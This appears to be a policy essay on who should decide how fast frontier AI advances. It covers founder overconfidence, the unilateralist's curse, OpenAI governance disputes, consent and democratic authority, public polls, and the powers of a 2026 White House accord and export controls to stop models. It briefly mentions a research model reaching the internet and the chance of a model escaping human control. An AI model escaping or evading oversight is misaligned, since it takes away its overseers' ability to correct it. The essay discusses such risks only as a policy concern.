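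Founders made the biggest difference. Shares fell by 5.9% on average when a young founder died suddenly and rose by 7.0% when an old one did. Jenter and colleagues suggest that founders have more control or are harder to remove, which magnifies the effects of both good and bad judgement. Recently listed companies also lost more than established ones. Anthropic has founders in control and listed last month, so it resembles the companies where one person mattered most. But it is also enormous, and large companies lost less than small ones. All these figures measure value to shareholders, and a leader who gambled with everyone's safety might still raise the share price.

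### Overconfidence

Optimism is probably the trait that matters most for pace, and economists have measured something like it. Chief executives usually have too much of their wealth tied up in their own company, so a prudent one cashes in share options when possible. Malmendier and Tate (2005), in *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, classed those who persistently held on to their options as overconfident. In *Who makes acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate, 2008), the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under these executives. Share prices fell by 0.9% when overconfident executives announced a merger and by 0.12% when others did.

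Overconfident executives tend to think that investors undervalue their company, so they dislike raising outside money and overspend mainly when their company already has cash. Anthropic has plenty of cash after its $81 billion share sale. But AI companies have raised outside money very eagerly, which does not fit the pattern well.

Malmendier and Tate (2015) themselves discuss weaknesses of the measure in *Behavioral CEOs*. An executive may hold on to options because of good private information, and a correlation with spending does not prove that overconfidence caused the spending. The measure would also work badly for founders, who keep shares to keep control. And an executive can be overconfident about profits but sober about safety.

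Still, overconfidence is common. By this measure, about 20% of chief executives were overconfident in the older data and about 40% in the newer. Even one overconfident AI leader may be enough to matter, and if five were drawn at random from the newer group, the chance that at least one was overconfident would be 92%.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that arises when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. Suppose each person will take the step only if they think it will do more good than harm. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen if one of them, in good faith, overestimates its value by enough. Auctions have a similar problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

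When each of N developers has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging a dangerous system as safe and deploying it, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them will do so.

The most optimistic developer determines the outcome because the others cannot outvote a launch. If errors follow a bell curve, the average of five estimates is correct in the long run, but the highest of the five is too high by about 1.2 standard deviations. This happens even if nobody is greedy or reckless, and adding a sixth careful company makes the expected overestimate larger.

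Real developers do not judge independently, because they read the same research, run similar tests and hire one another's staff. If their errors were identical, the chance of a launch would fall to 10%, the same as for a single developer. But all five would launch together, and their agreement would provide no more evidence than one developer's judgment. Shared incentives can also raise p for every developer. If the prospect of profit doubled it to 20%, at least one would launch 67% of the time with independent errors and 20% with identical ones.

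The table shows how much depends on the rule for deciding. It assumes that each of the five also has a 10% chance of judging a safe system dangerous.

| Who decides | Dangerous system launched, independent errors | Dangerous system launched, identical errors | Safe system blocked, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer can launch | 41% | 10% | 0.001% |
| One chosen developer decides for all | 10% | 10% | 10% |
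| Majority of the five | 0.9% | 10% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 10% | 41% |

A majority vote works very well as long as the errors are independent, but no rule helps if everyone makes the same mistake. The last row shows the curse in reverse, where one pessimist can block something good. A single rival can likewise block Anthropic's June pledge to slow down.

Leaders can also correct for the unilateralist's curse on their own. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but each of four decision-makers should wait until it is at least one standard deviation above zero. In effect, each should consider what it would mean if all the others had assessed the same system and held back. An AI leader who did this would treat rivals' caution as evidence of danger, despite the temptation to see it as a chance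 to get ahead.

Self-selection is another reason to expect AI company leaders to be too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people are unable to take a step only because they judged it harmful long ago and so never acquired the means. Researchers who think superintelligence is too dangerous to build seldom start companies to build it. The leaders of those companies are therefore selected for optimism, and even a majority vote among them would lean towards going ahead.

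One of their historical examples resembles the AI race. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and started Britain's atomic project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

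An obvious objection is that the world owes a lot to people who ignored the majority. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most of his peers would not have. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies were perhaps so deferential that a little extra rashness did them good. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their concession about history.

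In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) seems to me to treat mavericks more fairly, by asking what could stop a bad idea from causing harm.

A chemist can keep developing a doubtful molecule because years of drug trials will catch the side effects. The curse is dangerous where no such check exists, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies. In 2016, Armstrong cited future AI as a case that combines all three.

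### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI has already run a rough experiment in replacing a leader. On November 17, 2023, the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. They included Ilya Sutskever, a board member who had voted for the dismissal. Five days after the dismissal, OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and most of the directors who had opposed him left the board.

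During those days OpenAI briefly had a chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had said two months earlier that AI development should slow from a speed of ten to a one or two. Development didn't slow, but Shear had no time to change anything, so this is poor evidence about what a cautious leader could do with a year in the job. It is better evidence about who can keep the job, because the board had full legal authority and still could not hold out against the staff, who would soon be able to sell their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

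OpenAI's summary of a later review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development, though people often remember it as a fight about safety. The review found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Altman has apologised for how he dealt with a director he believed was harming the company, saying he should have shown "more grace and care".

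If Toner is right, a chief executive's candour matters because directors see very little of the company's research for themselves. A chief executive who controls what they hear can weaken their oversight without breaking any rule.

### Altman's candour in court

The question came up again this spring, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI reached trial. Musk, who had given it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. He wanted the court to remove Altman, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI in the High-Stakes Trial* reported that several witnesses, including former colleagues, described Altman as untruthful.

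Musk lost his lawsuit against OpenAI on May 18. The jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, and it did not rule on the merits, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding and suggested that an appeal would be difficult, according to The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal anyway, as quoted in Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*.

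The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman was dishonest. Sworn testimony from people who worked with him deserves some weight, especially since it resembles what the 2023 board said. But Musk runs a competing AI company, his lawyers set out to portray Altman as a liar, and some of the witnesses had fallen out with Altman years before. A reasonable reader could trust Altman less after hearing the testimony and still be unsure how OpenAI would behave under someone else.

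### Three dismissed researchers

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. The Associated Press reported that the three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the stated problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

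Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the researchers shared. A company with valuable secrets needs rules to protect them, and safety staff can break those rules like anyone else. Separately, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged the remaining staff from disagreeing openly about safety. In 2023 employees were the strongest check on OpenAI's board, and they are also best placed to notice if the company's leaders are taking risks. If they become afraid to talk to evaluators, outsiders will have to rely more on the leaders' honesty.

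### Changing their minds together

Altman's views on slowing down have changed a good deal, whereas we would expect each leader's views to stay fairly steady if character decided the pace. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he helped found OpenAI the same year. In May 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that the government license powerful models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". On November 30, 2026, a few hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's training delay, Altman wrote that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

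Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology in 2025 that he got "really angry" when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow things down. Just over a year later, he asked the whole industry to slow down. Musk compared AI to summoning a demon in 2014, signed the call for a pause in 2023 and started his own AI company within months.

By September 2026 all three supported slower progress, though Karpf thinks only Amodei is sincere. Three people with such different reputations are unlikely to have all changed their minds by coincidence. Their statements fit two explanations. They may have learned from the same events, since the Hugging Face attack gave everyone new evidence. They may also have found that calling for a slowdown requires little sacrifice while nobody has to slow down first.

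The companies' actions differ more. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or postponed some training, while Meta sped up. This looks like evidence that character matters, since all three companies face the same competition. But OpenAI had just had a serious incident, and Meta was behind. In the experiment on idealised races, people took more risks when they were behind. If Amodei ran Meta, he might well find reasons to hurry.

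### Who could remove them?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders own a company that holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's account of Anthropic's October filing. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days.

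This arrangement protects Anthropic's leaders both from shareholders who want them to go faster and from shareholders who think they are making a terrible mistake, so a great deal depends on the trust. Trustees without stock have less reason to favour speed, which is an advantage over an ordinary board. But the company can amend the trust's powers, and nobody knows whether the trustees would overrule Amodei in a dispute about pace, or whether the staff would side with them if they did. Having seven founders is some protection against one person's bad judgement, though less than seven independent people would provide, because they came from the same company and chose one another.

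OpenAI's nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the business and can replace them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received about a quarter of the shares, and nearly all of its directors also sat on the board of the business. So the same people were supposed to run the company and supervise it on the public's behalf. The Musk verdict did not change this structure.

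The foundation can change OpenAI's leadership, much as the nonprofit board could in 2023, but employees and investors now have far more to lose if a dismissal goes wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion, about ten times the figure at the time of the 2023 crisis. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is very unlikely to be dismissed, because he controls a majority of the votes.

Better checks at one company would reduce the risk only modestly. If one of the five developers in the earlier example never made an error, the chance that somebody launched the dangerous system would fall from 41% to 34%, because the other four could still launch it.

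## Who has the right to decide?

Even a wise and well-supervised chief executive would need a right to expose other people to danger, and being careful doesn't give them one. Companies claim this right because they build the models, experts because they understand them, and governments because they make the law. Everyone else has a claim too, because any disaster would also affect them.

### What companies can claim

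AI companies own their models, know more about them than anyone else and can act fast. When a research model got onto the internet in September, OpenAI could stop its own training without waiting for a court or a parliament. OpenAI also argues that commercial competition gives people choice and helps keep power from becoming concentrated. This is a serious argument, because a single authority in charge of all advanced AI would be dangerous too.

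The need for quick decisions only justifies letting AI companies make the urgent ones. An airline pilot can abandon a take-off without asking anyone, but pilots don't decide how safe airliners have to be. The companies' knowledge is an even weaker reason to let them decide, because they know more than everyone else partly by keeping their research secret.

Ownership has limits as well. A landlord can't store explosives in his own cellar under a block of flats. The philosopher Robert Nozick, one of the best-known defenders of property rights, accepted in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a community may forbid very risky activities if it compensates the people who lose out because of the ban.

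The alternative is to allow the activity and make the company pay for the risk. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, which amounts to an average of 8.2 million deaths. At $100,000 a life, far below the more than $13 million that US agencies use, the company would owe $820 billion, nearly the whole value of OpenAI. No company could afford to pay that for many models, and compensation after the disaster would be impossible because everyone would be dead.

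In November, OpenAI described how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence as a question "that society must answer". It did not explain how society would answer it, or what OpenAI would do in the meantime.

### When a risk needs consent

Any account of consent has to explain why a surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate but a driver doesn't need every pedestrian's permission to drive.

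The simplest rule would require everyone at risk to agree. It would forbid almost everything, because driving, heating a house and flying over a town all put strangers in some danger. Even if each of 8.2 billion people had only a one in a billion chance of refusing, the chance that all of them agreed would be about 0.03%. The rule would also block a ban on AI, since a patient hoping for a cure could refuse the delay.

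Another rule would allow any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, whether or not the people exposed to it consent. Most of the expected-value arguments for AI use this rule. It would let a factory give one neighbour cancer as long as its customers gained enough. The neighbour might reasonably object that the customers' gains don't justify harming her.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a middle position in "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003). He presumes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Others may override this right only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage. Driving more or less passes this test, because drivers endanger one another but all benefit from roads, and even people who never drive rely on ambulances and deliveries.

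Superintelligence does much worse on Hansson's test. The risk is almost entirely one-sided, since a farmer in Kenya can't expose Anthropic's founders to anything comparable. It is also far larger than the risks people usually exchange. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. The AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction is 5%, about 340 times a person's average yearly risk of dying in a road accident.

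A developer could reply that the farmer would still benefit on balance if AI cured the diseases most likely to kill her. If she has 40 years left, a 5% chance of dying now shortens her life by two years on average, and good enough medicine might add more than that. But the medicine would have to reach her. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, and ten years later most Africans who needed them still weren't getting them. To satisfy Hansson, a company would have to guarantee poor people a share of the benefits before it took the risk, and so far none has.

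Fair exchange is the most useful of these rules because it doesn't give every person a veto or treat anyone's life as only part of a total. But somebody has to judge whether the terms are fair, and a developer has an obvious interest in deciding that they are.

### Expertise and authority

Experts might seem the natural people to decide how fast frontier AI is deployed. Most people have never trained a model or studied how one fails, so a popular vote could easily rest on a misunderstanding. Experts, rather than voters, already set drug doses, and few people think that should change.

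In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl thought that decisions about nuclear strategy had passed from democratic control to a few specialists. He called this guardianship, after Plato's idea that the wise should rule. Dahl argued that guardians would need good moral judgement and a reliable concern for the public as well as technical knowledge. A physicist can calculate how many people a bomb would kill, but physics doesn't settle whether a government may threaten to kill them. Much of the strategists' supposed knowledge was also guesswork, since nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

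The same division applies to AI. A researcher may be able to estimate the chance that a model escapes human control, but whether 1% is too high is not a technical question. Experts may also want different things than the people they would decide for. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of US adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. The experts may well know more, but people who work in AI also tend to like it and earn a good living from it.

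Dahl accepted that citizens often delegate decisions to experts, as long as they can take those decisions back. Patients can change doctors, for example, and a legislature can overrule a drug regulator. By this standard, AI is further from democratic control than nuclear weapons were, because governments at least owned them.

The philosopher David Estlund makes a more basic objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that some people make better political decisions than others, but denies that this gives them a right to rule. Anyone who claims authority because they know more invites the reply, in Estlund's phrase, "who made you boss?" Estlund holds that political power needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and that reasonable people will always disagree about who is wise.

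Estimates of extinction risk range from 0.38% among superforecasters to 25% among AI safety leaders, so a government that handed the decision to one of these groups would largely determine the outcome by choosing the group.

Emergencies are harder for critics of expert rule, such as Estlund, to dismiss. In an example he discusses, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded after a plane crash. The passenger never agreed to take orders, but it would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks this gives the attendant real authority. If a dangerous model were spreading across the internet, the engineers who knew how to stop it could claim the same authority. But it would be strange to give that authority to people who had chosen to crash the plane, or to let it last after the rescue. Estlund also thinks a democratic procedure has authority partly because it tends to make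 better decisions than chance would, so a public that decided about AI without hearing from experts would have a weaker claim to be obeyed.

### Governments and foreigners

Among existing institutions, an elected government has the strongest claim to decide how fast frontier AI is deployed, because it can hire experts and still answer to voters. It already decides whether companies may build nuclear power stations or sell new drugs, and it can bind every company in its territory.

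The US government's claim to decide is weaker when it declines to use its power. The accord that President Trump and company leaders signed in September has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The administration still expects companies to police themselves. Voters also choose a president for many reasons, so an election win doesn't show that they support his AI policy. In a September poll, 67% of US adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and about 4 in 10 trusted neither major party on AI (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

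A larger difficulty is that the decision also affects foreigners. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and China about 17%, so the two governments that control nearly all the leading developers rule about a fifth of humanity. The other four-fifths would share the danger without any say in the decision, and China's own citizens can't vote their government out. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States or China.

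Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, explained why this is a problem for democracy itself in "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007). A group can't decide by vote who belongs to it, because it would first need to know who may vote on that. Goodin thinks the best answer is to include everyone whose interests the decision affects. But who is affected depends on what the group decides. If it votes against building a dangerous machine, nobody gets hurt, so people living nearby would seem to have had no right to vote. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

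Giving a vote to everyone a decision might affect is much less absurd for superintelligence, which might kill or cure anyone alive, than for a town's parking rules. Some philosophers would give people more say the more they have at stake, but here that would still mean roughly equal votes, since each person has one life to lose. If anything, it would favour the young, who have the most years at risk.

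No institution can hold such a vote. In the United Nations General Assembly, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion, and dictators vote on behalf of people they never consulted. Goodin suggests second-best measures, such as limiting what a country may do to outsiders and compensating those it harms. Compensation fails for extinction, as it did in Nozick's case, so outsiders would have to rely mostly on the limits for protection.

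People not yet born can't vote, and which of them will exist depends partly on the decision. The usual remedy is to appoint someone to speak for them. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review public bodies' decisions and make recommendations but can't block them. A commissioner for AI would also have to guess what future people want. They would surely want humanity to survive, but it is less clear how long they would accept waiting for better medicine.

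### Cambridge, 1976

Cambridge, Massachusetts, once let ordinary residents judge a frightening new technology. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory there for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists splice genes from one organism into another. Some biologists, including the Nobel laureate George Wald, feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease, while others considered the danger tiny. Federal guidelines published that June sorted experiments into four levels of containment, from P1 for the safest to P4 for the most dangerous.

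The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and on July 7 the city council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work. It later extended the halt. Less risky experiments continued. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology complied, and the city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Its chairman, Daniel Hayes, was a former mayor who sold heating oil. The other members included nurses, a doctor, a structural engineer and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught urban policy. None of them did recombinant DNA research.

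The board met about twice a week for four months. Its members first had to learn some biology. They then questioned scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and staged a debate in which supporters and opponents of the research challenged one another. Like a jury, the members could watch how each expert dealt with the other side's best objections, so they did not have to work out for themselves how likely an escape was.

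In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research, with more safeguards than the federal guidelines required. Laboratories had to train their staff, monitor their health and do extra tests on the bacteria they used, and a city committee would oversee the work. The council put these rules into law on February 7, seven months after the halt began, and prohibited P4 experiments.

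The panel approved most of the research on conditions the scientists could accept, though many of them had expected an ignorant panel to ban their work. Many biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge. The case is good evidence that lay people can handle a technical dispute if they have time, access to both sides and a specific question to answer. But it is only one case, and the city manager picked the members, so another panel might have decided differently. Dahl later proposed a more representative version in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), in which about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, would study one issue for a year with experts to advise them.

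A panel on superintelligence would face problems that the Cambridge board did not. The board could inspect an air filter or a sealed door, but nobody has an equally good test of whether an AI system will behave. Most of the relevant biology was public, while much of what is known about frontier models is secret. The panel would also have to work faster. Google released four models in seven weeks this autumn, and the Cambridge board would have needed more than 14 weeks to judge one.

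The most important difference is that the people who might catch a disease first lived near the laboratory, and the city had legal power over the building. A city that stopped a training run today would protect its residents very little, because another company could train a similar model elsewhere. Cambridge's limits also pushed some research out of the city. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team's work on the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England because it required P4 containment, which Cambridge did not allow. A group in California still succeeded first.

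### What people say they want

Nobody has convened a global equivalent of the Cambridge board, so opinion polls are the main evidence of what the public thinks. Pollsters have questioned Americans the most, and a majority want AI to advance more slowly.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked US adults in September whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. Labow (2026) published the results on October 8 in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. The Los Angeles Times reported that about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans answered "too fast", and people under 30 were more worried than those over 60. Pew Research Center had asked broadly the same question in February, with an added option for people who weren't sure, and got much the same result (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026).

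Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked instead what American AI companies should do. It offered four answers, including stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the full results. According to 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차*, the sample was 1,202 adults, interviewed from September 24 to 27, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

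| Poll of US adults, 2026 | Too fast, or should slow or stop | About right, or keep the pace | Too slow, or should speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | 77% (47% slow, 30% stop) | 14% | 5% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Very few people in any of these polls want AI to move faster, but the number who want to stop it depends heavily on the wording. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, very few thought AI should be stopped completely. A week later, 30% of respondents in Quinnipiac's poll chose to stop it until a safety evaluation. These answers are compatible because a temporary halt is much easier to accept than a permanent one.

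Answers about extinction depend just as much on the question. When Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?", 38% said they were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) concluded that 73% of Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. That is probably right, but it doesn't show how large they think the risk is, since a person can be somewhat concerned about a very small chance of something terrible. When ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October about the possible effects of AI, 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Even this lower figure is remarkable, and it is the better guide to how many people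 are seriously alarmed.

Roser compared five surveys by different organisations and found that differences in wording did not change the general picture. In all five, more Americans were negative about AI than positive, although many chose a neutral answer when one was offered. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. Roser included only surveys that recruit people at random, because surveys that anyone can join can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20% of young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's random sample. The CBS survey therefore deserves less weight, because its pollster, YouGov, draws on a panel of volunteers.

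Opinion elsewhere is more favourable. In the 32 countries of Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), almost as many people said AI products made them excited as nervous, and often the same people said both. Asians and Latin Americans were more excited on average, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. The survey is weaker evidence about humanity as a whole than it looks, because Ipsos interviews people online, which in poorer countries favours educated city dwellers, and its average gives a small country as much weight as India. It also asked about products and services, and someone who likes a translation app may have no view on superintelligence.

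### What a poll can authorise

A poll can refute a claim that the public has agreed to something. AI companies can't say that Americans endorse the present pace when only 14% choose it. They also can't easily say that Americans trust them to decide, because 74% told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Polls are much worse at showing what should happen instead. In Quinnipiac's sample, 77% wanted AI companies to slow down or stop, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, so at least 46% must hold both views. The two views may be compatible, since 81% also put safety ahead of leading the race, but nobody asked respondents how much of the lead they would give up. Independent safety standards had 86% support even if they slowed development. People might have answered differently if the question had included a specific consequence, such as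 a cancer drug arriving three years late.

People also agree more about the pace of AI development than about who should set it. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a survey of 1,001 registered voters in December 2025, in which 8 in 10 favoured careful development over rapid development. Asked who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Although the industry came first, 72% of voters did not choose it, so companies can hardly claim a mandate from this result.

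Even a clear majority in a poll doesn't give anyone authority. The pollster chooses the question, and the people who answer haven't heard the evidence tested, as the Cambridge board had, and won't have to live under their answers as law. A random sample of Americans can't consent on behalf of Brazilians, and under Hansson's test a majority can't waive a minority's right to fair treatment. A poll can still give elected politicians a reason to act and make it harder for them to claim that nobody wants them to.

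### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

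The statement sensibly gives both experts and the public a say. Scientists would judge whether superintelligence was safe, and the public whether it was worth having. Neither could approve it alone, which fits Dahl's point that technical knowledge answers only part of the question.

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a poll of 2,000 US adults, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), conducted between September 29 and October 5. In it, 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or wanted none ever. That result probably overstates support for a ban, because few people would say they want something unproven and uncontrollable.

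The condition doesn't specify whether the public means Americans or everyone, how large a majority counts as strong, or who would ask the question, and these details could decide the outcome. A vote in the United States today would almost certainly go against superintelligence, but Ipsos' results suggest that a vote in Asia might be closer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that Southeast Asians were also the most willing to trust their own governments to regulate AI, so they might be content to let those governments decide.

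Supporters of faster progress object that the statement treats a ban as the neutral starting point. People who die waiting for a cure never agreed to wait, and the statement doesn't require their buy-in for the ban. The objection is fair, so a public vote should weigh the harm of delay as seriously as the danger of superintelligence. But a mistaken ban would be easier to correct than a loss of control, which no vote could reverse. The public could lift the ban a year later, though that would be too late for some patients.

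## Who can stop a frontier model today?

Only the developer can reliably stop a frontier model at every stage. Governments have the most power at release, when the model becomes available outside the company, and the least during training, when few outsiders know it exists.

Four tests measure an actor's power over a frontier model: whether it can block training, block the company's internal use of the model, block or reverse a release, and demand information or impose fines. An actor that can only demand information or impose fines can make these activities more expensive, but the company still decides whether to go ahead with them.

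### The White House accord

The newest American arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, gives nobody the power to stop a frontier model. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

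Infosecurity Magazine lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into computer systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
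4. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer covers training, which most laws barely touch. But the accord lists these measures only as things companies "should" do, as Eastland noted, and it includes no penalties. It gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, according to Outlook India. It also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*), so one company could hire a strict auditor and another a lenient one, and both would comply. An auditor who finds something alarming reports it to the company's own directors, and at Meta, Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace the directors.

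Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord's main effect so far may be political, because the administration will find it harder to reject outside audits now that the president has signed a document recommending them. Sacks had dismissed outside assessments of AI as "pseudoscience", and other officials distrusted the evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members often favour slowing AI.

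Congress has added nothing binding. Bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by the day of the accord, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reports that a Republican objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's AI safety bill that week.

On October 4 Trump announced the leaders of a Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers and others (CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026)), but Trump did not say what powers it would have (The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026)). It has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early February if that period began with the announcement. One proposed topic is whether the law should require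 AI companies to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government (Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the task force, vowed to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate (The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*).

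### The June shutdown

Michael's threat is believable because the government has done this once. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports and takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, so an export ban can apply to a company's own foreign staff. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Agencies in the same department had tested Fable and approved its launch only days earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after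 Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026).

The legal basis is plausible but shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* that the letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other covers goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner.

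The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

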